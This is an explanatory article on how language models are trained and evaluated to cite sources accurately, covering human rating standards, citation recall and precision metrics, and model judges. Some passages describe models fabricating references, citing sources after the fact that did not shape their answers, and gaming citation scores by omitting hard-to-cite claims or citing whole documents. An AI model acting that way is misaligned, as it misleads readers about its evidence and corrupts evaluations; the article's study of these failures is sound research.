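# Training language models to cite accurately

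## What has to be right for a citation to be accurate?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and many of them now include citations in their answers. A citation can be a web link, a bibliographic reference or a quoted snippet, as long as it is there to support a claim, which is a single checkable statement in the answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the word in the same broad way. Some citations point to a page or paper that never existed. Others point to a real page that does not support the claim. Researchers have been trying for several years to train models to avoid both faults, which is difficult partly because an accurate citation has to meet several requirements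 at once.

Citations were originally meant as much to help with training as to help readers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described an OpenAI system that answered questions using a text-only web browser. People had to judge thousands of its answers. Without sources, a person judging an answer about why some words count as rude, for example, would have to research the question first, which the paper called "difficult and subjective". With the source passages next to the answer, the judge mostly has to compare two pieces of text. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gave much the same reason for using citations in GopherCite, a DeepMind system. Its developers preferred word-for-word quotations to links because a person can check a quotation faster than a whole web page. They also wanted to help users, who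 otherwise must either trust a model's claim or look it up themselves.

A citation lets readers check whether a passage supports a claim, which is easier than checking whether the claim is true. This only helps if someone compares the claim with the passage. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four early AI search engines and warned of a "facade of trustworthiness", in which answers are fluent and contain links, so a reader new to the subject will struggle to fault them.

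### How a model learns to write answers

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with governors, senators and fragments of web pages. Pretraining teaches a model only to continue text, and it can continue a reference list in the same way, with plausible authors and a plausible journal.

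Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats the prediction exercise on a much smaller set of chosen example answers, so that the model learns to reproduce their form. For citations, the examples are answers with good citations. Nakano and colleagues collected theirs by recording people searching the web and quoting from pages. Menick and colleagues had an existing model write tens of thousands of candidate answers and kept only those that human raters approved.

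Besides imitation, developers can use comparisons between answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It can then score the quality of any new answer with a single number. The easiest way to use that score is reranking, or best-of-N, in which the system draws N answers, scores them all and shows the user the top one. WebGPT drew as many as 64. Reinforcement learning (RL), unlike reranking, changes the answering model's parameters. It has the model write answers, scores each one, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In what Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a check on the final answer instead of a reward model.

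The preference optimisation method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the answering model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

All of these methods push a model towards whatever the examples or scores capture, and Lambert warns that a reward signal is at best a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, a rater who sees a claim and a quotation can reward a quotation that fits the claim, but can't see whether the model used the quoted passage when it wrote the claim.

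### Three routes to a citation

A model can cite from memory, without a document in its context, by generating the reference from its parameters just as it generates the rest of the sentence. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers published up to February 2025 and found only 25 that dealt with this approach, most of which tested existing models without trying to improve them. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) argues that citing from memory may be the more honest approach, since the knowledge and the citation both come from inside the model. That argument has some force for things the model learned in pretraining, but nothing in the process ensures that the cited document exists.

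Most systems instead retrieve documents when the question arrives and give them to the model before it answers, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Nakano and colleagues had their model issue written commands to search, follow a link, scroll and quote. Each quote command stored an extract along with the page's title and domain. When the browsing ended, the model received the question and the stored extracts, and wrote its answer from those. GopherCite passed the question to Google Search and showed the model the resulting pages, and the model then wrote its claim first and the supporting quotation second. A constraint on the output allowed only exact strings from the retrieved page inside the quotation marks, so GopherCite could not invent a quotation, but it could still choose a poor one for the claim it had already written.

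The remaining route is to write the answer first and then search for sources for each claim. Schreieder and colleagues found that 18% of the approaches that draw on outside documents do this, while 58% retrieve documents before writing. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents, and in a few, the model starts a search partway through its answer. Searching afterwards can find an excellent source that may serve the reader well, but the answer wasn't based on that source, because it was finished before the search began.

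A commercial deep research agent searches the web over many steps and then writes a long report with citations. It has documents in its context for most of this work, but its developers rarely publish enough for an outsider to tell whether a given link came from a page the agent opened or from memory.

### Five tests

Suppose a chatbot writes, "In a twelve-week trial of 200 adults with high blood pressure, magnesium tablets lowered systolic pressure by 6 points," and links to a journal article. The sentence and the study are invented for this example. The citation can go wrong on any of five points: existence, topic, support, influence and truth.

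The first thing to check is whether the cited source exists, because that is the easiest. If a link opens an error page and no journal ever published the article, the reference is fabricated. A dead link alone does not prove fabrication, since real pages often disappear. Rao and colleagues separated the two cases by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a link as invented only if the archive had no copy from any date, which was true of 3% to 13% of links, depending on the system. They also point to subtler inventions that a link check will miss, such as a real paper listed under the wrong authors or a quotation that does not appear on the cited page.

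A claim can be true even if the reference cited for it is fabricated. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes a report that put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion. Other sources confirmed the figure, but the page cited for it had apparently never existed.

A citation can point to a real article on the wrong topic, such as an article about magnesium in vineyard soil cited for a claim about a different subject. Systems that retrieve documents rarely get the topic this wrong, because search engines are built to match pages to a subject. For the same reason, being on topic is only weak evidence that a citation is accurate in other ways.

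Support is much harder to get. Suppose a sentence says that magnesium tablets lowered blood pressure by 6 points, and the cited article describes the right trial, with the right tablets and patients, but reports a fall of 2 points, or a fall of 6 points only among patients over seventy. Someone who skims the article will see magnesium and blood pressure and be satisfied, but the article does not establish the sentence, so this is a mismatched citation. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard test, which is whether an ordinary reader would agree that the statement holds "according to" the source. The error can be small. In a real example from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, an AI-written report said that a British competition inquiry into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the closing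 date as 3 November.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports, fetched every cited page, and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific facts. For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the check on facts. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of pages were relevant, but fewer than half of the citations supported the facts. Onweller and colleagues call this last measure "factual accuracy", which is confusing because it only tests whether the cited page supports the claim. A true claim fails if the page doesn't contain the fact. A language model did the scoring and failed any claim that the page left uncertain, so the exact percentages should be treated with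 some caution, but the drop from relevance to support is large.

The source must also have influenced what the model wrote, and a footnote check can't reveal whether it did. Suppose the article reports a fall of exactly 6 points. The model may have read that figure in the article, or it may have remembered the figure from pretraining, written the sentence, and then cited whichever article looked closest. The text is identical in both cases. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the second case post-rationalisation. Their example is a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany, as it would have without any documents, and then cites a retrieved page that agrees.

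Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into another retrieved passage, the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. The summary is very unlikely to have been the source of the answer, since the model had given the same answer before the four words were added.

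Whether the source influenced the answer may not matter much to a reader who opens the source and finds that it supports the claim. It matters more when nobody checks, or when the document is so technical that checking is hard, which is Wallat and colleagues' concern about law and medicine. A model that had the 6 points from memory would have written 6 even if the article had said 2, so the match between them was luck. A model can also draw on an article and garble it, so that the article influences the claim but doesn't support it. The tests for existence, topic and support get progressively harder, but influence is separate from that sequence.

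Influence is usually called "faithfulness", but many papers use the same word for support. Wallat and colleagues set out to separate the two senses, though they define a faithful citation as one whose source both supports the statement and played a causal role in producing it. From here on, faithfulness means only that the cited source influenced the answer. Findings that other papers report as faithfulness come under support if they concern whether a source backs a claim.

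A citation can be accurate even when the claim it supports is false. Suppose the article exists, concerns the right trial and reports a fall of 6 points, and the model took the number straight from it, but a clerk at the clinic mistyped the data and the real fall was 1 point. The model's sentence is then false, though nothing is wrong with its citation. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left this question out of their test. They treat the source as given, do not judge whether a statement is factual, and leave the quality of sources to a separate assessment. Menick and colleagues write in their abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Their system, GopherCite, had no defence against bad sources, and its developers passed along whatever pages Google Search returned.

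## How do human raters check that a source supports a claim?

A rater reads a question, an answer and the text that the answer cites, then decides whether the text establishes the answer. Often several raters judge the same answer and the majority verdict is used. Researchers have to decide what raters should do when a sentence is ambiguous, when the source covers only half of it, or when the rater already knows the fact. These rules affect both training and evaluation, because the ratings are used in both.

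### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues call their standard "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. In their running example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". No source can support that sentence on its own, because it doesn't say who "he" is or when he was 25. A rater has to read the reply as the complete statement "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released."

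A sentence meets the standard if it satisfies four conditions:

- The system supplies the source text along with the sentence.
- The sentence has a clear meaning in its context.
- That meaning, once spelled out, is a statement and not, say, a question.
- The statement passes the "according to" test, at a chosen level of confidence.

The source doesn't have to contain the statement word for word. In the Harrison example, the source gives his date of birth and the month of the album's release, and the rater subtracts one from the other.

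Rashkin and colleagues turned this definition into two yes-or-no questions. The rater first sees the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and says whether all of the information in the answer is understandable. If the rater says yes, the source appears, and the rater says whether it supports all of that information. The researchers hid the source at first because people are used to filling in what a speaker leaves out. A rater who can see the source will use it to supply a missing name without noticing that the answer never gave one.

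An answer fails the second question if it changes a small detail, leaves out important context or words something misleadingly, even if the rest is right. Five raters from a team of nine full-time staff in Hyderabad judged each answer. The team had trained for the task but had no background in linguistics.

To check that the ratings measured what they were supposed to, Rashkin and colleagues compared small models that were given the relevant document with similar models that had only the conversation. Among the answers that made sense, raters judged about 88% to be supported when the model had the document and 22% to 25% when it did not.

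The researchers also had raters judge the human-written reference answers in their test sets, and many failed. In a set of chats based on Wikipedia, only 16% of the understandable reference answers passed, largely because the writers had added their own opinions and stories. Among reference summaries of news articles, 54% passed. Neither group of writers had been told to stay within the source. Developers who want examples of well-supported answers therefore can't assume that human-written text is supported by its source.

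### Separate questions or one overall choice

For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues showed raters a question and two candidate answers. Each answer had a claim and a quotation, with the title of the page the quotation came from. The rater ticked "plausible" if the claim was a reasonable reply to the question and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then the rater picked the better answer and explained why in at least seven words.

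Raters can find an answer plausible but not supported, or supported but not plausible. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a passage describing it as a Roman Catholic church in the town. The raters found this plausible but not supported, because the passage does not mention fame. When asked whether websites on the Tor network get free domains, GopherCite answered that they use pseudo-domain names ending in ".onion". Its quotation supported this, but the raters did not consider it a reasonable reply to the question.

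Menick and colleagues recruited raters in the UK who had English as a first language and at least an undergraduate degree. They gave the first 100 a set of 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. To stay in the pool, a rater had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on overall preference, on "supported" and on "plausible". Only 24 of the 100 qualified. After three more rounds the pool had 113 members, who provided all of the training data. In evaluations, either three of these raters or six people from a wider pool, who had to pass an attention check, judged each answer. A tied vote counted as a failure.

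Selecting raters who agree with the researchers makes ratings more consistent, but if the researchers have a blind spot, they will select raters who share it.

Some evidence suggests that the chosen raters did read the quotations. Menick and colleagues paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, and raters passed only 3.5% of the pairs. They passed 83.5% when the quotation was the paragraph that a human annotator had picked as containing the answer. Since raters rejected some evidence even when a person had chosen it, a model's score on this task should be compared with 83.5% rather than 100%.

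WebGPT's raters also compared two answers, but Nakano and colleagues gave them a longer procedure. A rater read the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two on unsupported information, usefulness and coherence, then gave an overall verdict. The instructions put unsupported information first among the criteria, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question.

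Only the final verdict went into training, reduced to better, worse or equal, and the intermediate steps were optional most of the time. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other judgements, but this did not make it noticeably more accurate. The reward model therefore learned which answer people preferred overall, and a well-organised answer with one unsupported claim could still beat a dull one whose claims were all supported. GopherCite's "supported" box is a cleaner signal for training citations, but the overall verdict has the advantage of not rewarding an irrelevant answer just because it matches its source.

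### Quotations and links

A quotation is quicker to check than a link because the rater doesn't have to find the relevant passage first. A link is also much harder to reject than a quotation, because the rater has to read enough of the page to be confident that it contains no supporting passage. Menick and colleagues contrast GopherCite with LaMDA, a Google dialogue system of the same period, which showed only a web address and so left users to find the passage themselves.

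The researchers also hid each quotation's web address so that raters would judge the evidence on its own rather than start researching the topic. The reward model also saw only the quotation, so it judged from the same material as the raters.

Raters who see only a quotation can miss context that changes its meaning. If a striking result appears in one paragraph of a trial report and is withdrawn in the next, a rater who sees only the first paragraph will follow the instructions correctly and still tick "supported". Nakano and colleagues saw a related problem with their ratings, which reward a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, whether or not those references fairly reflect the evidence. They suggested having models look for evidence both for and against a claim.

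### The 2023 audit of AI search engines

The raters in Liu and colleagues' audit worked from links. The audit covered Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023, so its figures describe early products and are weak evidence about current ones. Its method is still worth knowing in detail because it quantified two different ways in which an answer's citations can fall short.

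The researchers sent each engine the same 1,450 queries. These included old Google searches, essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, and new Reddit questions, which the researchers submitted immediately, before any search engine could index the replies. The 34 raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Before starting, each rater read guidelines, rated five sample answers and received personal feedback.

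A rater first saw the answer without its citations and scored how fluent and how helpful it was. Next, the rater removed any sentences that needed no source, such as questions to the user. Finally, the rater checked each cited page against its sentence and chose full, partial or no support. There were also options for a page that wouldn't open or that both supported and contradicted the sentence. If a page gave any support, the rater pasted in the sentences that provided it. If a sentence had several citations, the rater also judged whether the pages together supported all of it.

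Liu and colleagues computed two scores from these judgements. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a source that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that do useful work:

citation precision = (F + P) / N

Here N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their sentence. P is the number that partially support their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count toward P. If one of the pages had supported both benefits, the other would have lowered the engine's score.

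An engine could get high recall but very low precision by citing every page on the web after every sentence. It could also get high precision by citing a source for one easily supported sentence and leaving the rest uncited. Citation F1 combines the two scores as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

| Engine (early 2023) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
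|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, 51.5% of sentences had full support and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. YouChat lowered the first average because it often gave no citations. The other three engines averaged 65% of sentences with full support.

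The engine with the least accurate citations was rated most helpful, and the one with the most accurate was rated least helpful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation accuracy and helpfulness, though four engines are too few to make this strong evidence. They offer a plausible explanation: Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, and copied text nearly always matches its source, whether or not it answers the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution. This fault, which GopherCite's "plausible" box was meant to catch, shows why a support score alone is a poor training target.

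### How far raters agree, and what they cost

For most of the audit, one person rated each answer. To see how much that mattered, Liu and colleagues had three people rate a sample of 250 answers. Pairs of raters agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence. That is weaker agreement than it seems, because two people who ignored the page and answered yes at random three times in four would agree more than 60% of the time.

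In a study by Rashkin and colleagues, raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 to 0.79, depending on the task. WebGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. They were choosing between whole answers, which leaves more room for taste, so their lower agreement doesn't mean they were more careless.

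Taking a majority vote can remove much of the error in raters' judgements if their mistakes are independent. For example, if each rater is wrong on one judgement in ten, two raters will disagree 18% of the time, much as in the 2023 audit. A majority of three will be wrong about 3% of the time, and a majority of five about 1%. But if raters tend to make the same mistakes, voting won't correct them.

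Raters seem to share some mistakes. Two researchers on Rashkin and colleagues' team rated 50 examples from each of two tasks and discussed them until they agreed. On whether the source supported the answer, the paid raters matched the researchers 78% of the time for conversational answers and 86% for news summaries, less often than they matched each other. On whether a news summary was understandable by itself, they matched the researchers no better than chance. Most of the disagreements involved vague wording, which the researchers tended to fail and the paid raters tended to pass. More votes from the same paid team would not have fixed that. However, the sample was small and the researchers had helped write the standard, so their stricter reading is not necessarily right.

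Careful reading is slow. Liu and colleagues paid raters a dollar for each answer with citations, which took about four minutes to rate. In the Hyderabad study, rating a conversational answer took 137 seconds when regular rating began and 73 seconds once the raters had practice, but five raters judged each answer, so each still required about six minutes of paid work. A news summary took more than four minutes per rater even after practice. WebGPT's comparisons took about ten minutes each, and Nakano and colleagues collected around 21,500 of them, or roughly 3,600 hours of work. The five busiest contractors supplied about half of WebGPT's data, including comparisons and recorded browsing sessions.

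### Where raters go wrong

Raters' most serious weakness is probably that they miss small errors of paraphrase. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT invented fewer facts than the model it was built on, but they did not test this directly because raters found it hard to spot subtle inventions. They also report that WebGPT's remaining false statements were typically mistakes in rewording or combining sources rather than wild inventions. This is a problem for training on human ratings, because as a model improves, a growing share of its remaining errors are ones that raters miss, and a missed error earns the same reward as a correct sentence.

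When a source supports only part of a sentence, the verdict depends on the rating rules. Suppose the article cited for the earlier invented sentence about magnesium tablets confirms the twelve weeks, the 200 adults and the high blood pressure but gives a different result. Under the AIS standard, the sentence fails. In the 2023 audit, the citation would get "partial support" but would still count against the engine if it were the sentence's only citation. A WebGPT rater could mark the wrong figure as unsupported and still prefer the answer overall. Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences because they knew of no clear definition of a single claim, though they acknowledge that a sentence often contains several. It is also often unclear whether a citation after two sentences is meant to cover both.

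Long sources take more time to check and seem to produce less agreement among raters. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, news summaries were the slowest to rate and had the lowest alpha on support. Both the summaries and their source articles were longer than the other answers and sources, so the two effects can't be separated. Raters improved with practice. A team leader who checked samples of their work approved 67% of the first batch of summary ratings and all of them from the fourth batch on.

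These studies offer very little evidence about specialist subjects. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to flag any source that required expert knowledge to understand, and left flagged items out of their scores. That was sensible for testing a rating method, but the agreement figures therefore describe material that a layperson can follow. The raters in the other three studies were not specialists either, although many had degrees. A general rater checking a claim about drug interactions or tax law can confirm that the words match the source, but may not notice that a technical term in the source means something else.

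Even on easy subjects, raters bring in knowledge from outside the source. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films, and an answer that gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the source doesn't identify the three films as the trilogy. Most people won't notice that they supplied that fact. Names cause the same problem. One answer said that Ann Veneman had received a university award, but the source referred only to "Veneman" and "she". Three of the five raters rejected the answer and two accepted it.

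The studies gave raters different rules about outside knowledge. The Hyderabad team was to assume nothing beyond the text. WebGPT's raters could count a claim as supported if it was common knowledge. Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the world, including "The sky is blue." Without a citation, that sentence would pass in WebGPT's study and fail in Liu's, so support rates from different studies can't be compared directly.

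GopherCite's raters could use their own knowledge only to reject an answer. If they knew that an answer was false, they were to mark it unsupported, however well the quotation matched. This rule probably kept some false answers out of the training data, but it also meant that the label for a false claim with a well-matched quotation depended on whether the rater knew the subject.

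## How is citation quality scored automatically?

Rating citations by hand takes minutes per answer, and training a model can require ratings for tens of thousands of answers, so researchers looked for software that could replace human raters. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) set out scoring rules that many later papers follow. Its benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), is a fixed set of questions with a fixed method for scoring the answers.

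ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets. The system under test searches Wikipedia or a large web crawl, both cut into 100-word passages, and writes an answer that cites passages after its sentences. An entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text establishes what another says, then checks the citations in place of a human rater.

### Recall, precision and F1

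Citation recall is the average score of all sentences in an answer. To score a sentence, the software joins the passages it cites and uses the entailment model to check whether the joined text entails the sentence. The sentence scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A sentence without citations also scores 0.

Citation precision gives each citation a score of 1 or 0 and averages over all citations. A citation can only score 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1. It must also not be superfluous, which in ALCE means that both of these hold:

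- The cited passage can't support the sentence alone.
- The sentence's other citations still support it after the citation is removed.

If two passages each support the whole sentence, neither counts as superfluous. Gao and colleagues allowed this on purpose because careful writers often give more than one source for an important claim.

Later papers, including *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine ALCE's two scores into citation F1, the same harmonic mean as in the audit of AI search engines. Here is how the scores work out for an invented answer with five sentences and three passages, A, B and C:

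| Sentence | Cites | What the passages support | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A supports the sentence | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | A, B | B supports the sentence alone, A does not | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | C | C does not support the sentence | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | none | – | 0 | – |
| 5 | none | – | 0 | – |

Recall is 2/5, or 0.40. Precision is 2/4, or 0.50, because A is unnecessary in the second sentence and C does not support the third. F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44.

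If the last three sentences are deleted, recall becomes 2/2 and precision 2/3, so F1 rises to 0.80. The answer now contains less information, and the support for the two remaining sentences hasn't changed. A system can therefore raise its F1 by leaving out whatever is hard to cite, so citation scores need to be reported with measures of coverage and correctness.

Gao and colleagues tested a cheat of this kind. They used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that same result. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%. A passage always supports its own first two sentences, so the remaining 1.3% is presumably the entailment model's error. But the answers contained only 18.9% of the short answers that the dataset expected, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT when it was given five passages. For questions without short answers, ALCE uses a language model to write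 three claims from a human reference answer, and the entailment model checks whether the new answer establishes each one.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE's precision is flawed because its entailment model outputs only yes or no. The earlier sentence about cycling cites one page for cardiovascular health and another for cholesterol. Both citations count, because removing either one leaves the sentence without full support. If the sentence also cited a second page about cholesterol, ALCE would mark both cholesterol pages as superfluous, since either could be removed as long as the other stayed. Precision for the sentence would fall to 1/3. All three citations would count under the rule that Liu and colleagues gave their human raters.

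The choice of metric can affect citation scores more than the choice of model. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's metric and with a revised one. Recall differed by 1 to 5 points and precision by 9 to 33. GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision was 40% under ALCE's metric and 72% under the revised one, so precision figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same metric.

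### From entailment models to model judges

ALCE's entailment model is TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter network. Its developers trained it on six public datasets of paired texts, including claims that people had checked against evidence. It takes a premise (here, the joined passages) and a hypothesis (the sentence) and outputs "1" if the premise establishes the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues tried prompting ChatGPT to recognise partial support, but the results were poor.

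As general models improved, researchers began to use them as judges. A model judge needs no special training. It receives the claim, the source and written instructions much like those for a human rater, and it can give graded answers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, used GPT-4o this way to score answers about long documents, where each citation points to particular sentences. Their scoring has three parts:

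- **Recall.** GPT-4o reads all the snippets that a statement cites and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
- **Need for a citation.** If a statement cites nothing, GPT-4o decides whether it is an introduction, a transition, or a summary of or inference from what the answer has already said. Such a statement scores 1, and any other uncited statement scores 0.
- **Precision.** Each citation scores 1 if it supports at least part of its statement.

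Suppose that in the five-sentence answer above, passage A contains part of the second sentence and the last sentence is only a summary. ALCE's scores don't change, but under LongCite's rules recall is 3/5 and precision is 3/4, so F1 is 0.67 instead of 0.44.

A rule that accepts partial support lets a model cheat in another way, by citing the whole document after every statement. To catch this, Zhang and colleagues also report the average length of the cited text. GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens (words or word fragments), or about six sentences. LongCite-8B, a much smaller model they trained for the task, averaged 85 tokens.

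TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, has since adopted graded scoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides its human assessments. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used the same three grades, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. In their prompt for GPT-4o, they suggest the "according to" test and warn that a fluent answer may contain slight inaccuracies. Unlike LongCite, they count every sentence without a citation as unsupported. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports the same grades and weights, with the open model GPT-OSS 120B as the automatic judge.

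Scorers also differ in which sentences they treat a citation as covering. Onweller and colleagues' software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so it checks a whole paragraph against one closing link. ALCE would check only the last sentence and give the uncited ones a recall of 0.

Small specialised checkers are still used because they are cheap to run. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) scores its citations with two of them, MiniCheck and HHEM, and reports that they match large judges at a fraction of the cost. Even simpler methods can do well on familiar data. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) compared trained and model-based evaluators with measures of word overlap and general similarity in meaning, and found that their confidence intervals overlapped within a single dataset. This may be because a supported claim usually repeats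 words from its source. If so, such a dataset is a poor test of whether a method can catch the rarer claims that repeat the words but change the meaning.

None of these scorers tests whether the source influenced the answer.

### How far the scorers agree with people

Gao and colleagues compared ALCE with human ratings of three systems. The entailment model matched the raters on 85.1% of recall verdicts and 77.6% of precision verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. When ALCE marked a citation as unnecessary, the raters agreed only 66% of the time, which Gao and colleagues attributed to citations that only partly support a statement.

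They also used ALCE's recall score to pick the best of four ChatGPT answers to each question. On one dataset, this raised recall from 75.3% to 83.9% when measured by ALCE, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% when judged by people. Nearly half of the apparent gain came from picking answers whose recall ALCE overestimated. The same thing can happen when developers use scorers to filter training data or as rewards. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a citation score makes up a fifth of the reward.

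ALCE's scorer did much worse on LongCite's material. Zhang and colleagues rated 1,064 statements and 909 citations by hand. Agreement with these human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.25 for ALCE's scorer and 0.59 for GPT-4o on recall, and 0.15 and 0.66 on precision. ALCE's scorer also ranked two of their models in the wrong order. The comparison favours GPT-4o somewhat, because the annotators followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, including giving credit for partial support.

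Early results for model judges were mixed. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time on answers from Microsoft's New Bing, but warns that the result may be inflated because New Bing itself ran on GPT-4. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets into a broader test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Even after fine-tuning on the task, GPT-3.5 reached only about 80% on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels), compared with about 50% for random guessing. With prompting alone, GPT-4 averaged 73% on four of the datasets and 79% on the other three. On questions written by specialists in their own fields, no model scored above 62%.

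Newer judges are much stronger models than the ones behind these figures, and they have been tested on larger and more varied data. Thakur and colleagues had NIST's assessors grade 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch, and GPT-4o gave the same grade 56% of the time. On a second set of topics, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, agreement was 72%. Some of that increase may come from assessors deferring to GPT-4o's grade.

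The assessors also made errors, so the 56% is not a measure of GPT-4o's accuracy. In a study of the disagreements, an independent person re-graded 537 pairs. That person's grades had a kappa of 0.27 with GPT-4o's and 0.07 with the original assessors'. Both values are low, but they suggest that GPT-4o graded these pairs more accurately than the assessors did.

Four studies from 2026 tested judges on specialised or complicated material. *Verifiable by Construction* covers clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, *GANDR* covers legal answers, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* covers AI search that goes beyond text. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues used LongCite's prompts to trace errors through the parts of a deep research system.

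| Study | Judge | Items | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70 | kappa 0.81 and 0.86 | kappa 0.85 |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | 102 and 101 | 80% to 95% agreement | 88% agreement on 49 other claims |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 | kappa 0.62, 76% agreement | kappa 0.71 |
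| *GANDR* | a language model inside the system | 131 | kappa 0.28, 46% agreement | kappa 0.85 |

The clinical judge did about as well as a second human annotator. Its format was easy, since each claim came with a short quotation and the judge chose among three grades. Hirsch and colleagues' method had to choose among six error labels, such as hallucination or insufficient citation.

The legal result is the most worrying, because two law-trained annotators had little trouble agreeing with each other. The tool and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked proper support but gave different reasons. The annotators agreed with 15 of the tool's 35 "miscited" labels. A tool like this may still help flag claims for a lawyer to read, but it doesn't reliably identify what is wrong with them. The annotators were also collaborators on the project, so their agreement with each other may be somewhat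 inflated.

High agreement with human labels can mean very little when nearly all the items have the same correct label. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives a clear example, though it concerns whether references exist, not whether they support a claim. Its judge matched human labels on 96% of 50 citations, passing the 90% threshold set in advance. But 88% of those citations were real, so labeling every citation "real" would have scored 88%. On a later set with 73 fabricated references, the judge detected 78% of them.

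Agreement between two model judges is even weaker evidence. *L-MARS* (2025), another legal AI system, had models from two companies label 57 claims. Their agreement (a kappa of 0.68) cleared the project's threshold of 0.55, but a blinded human check of 65 claims fell short of its own threshold.

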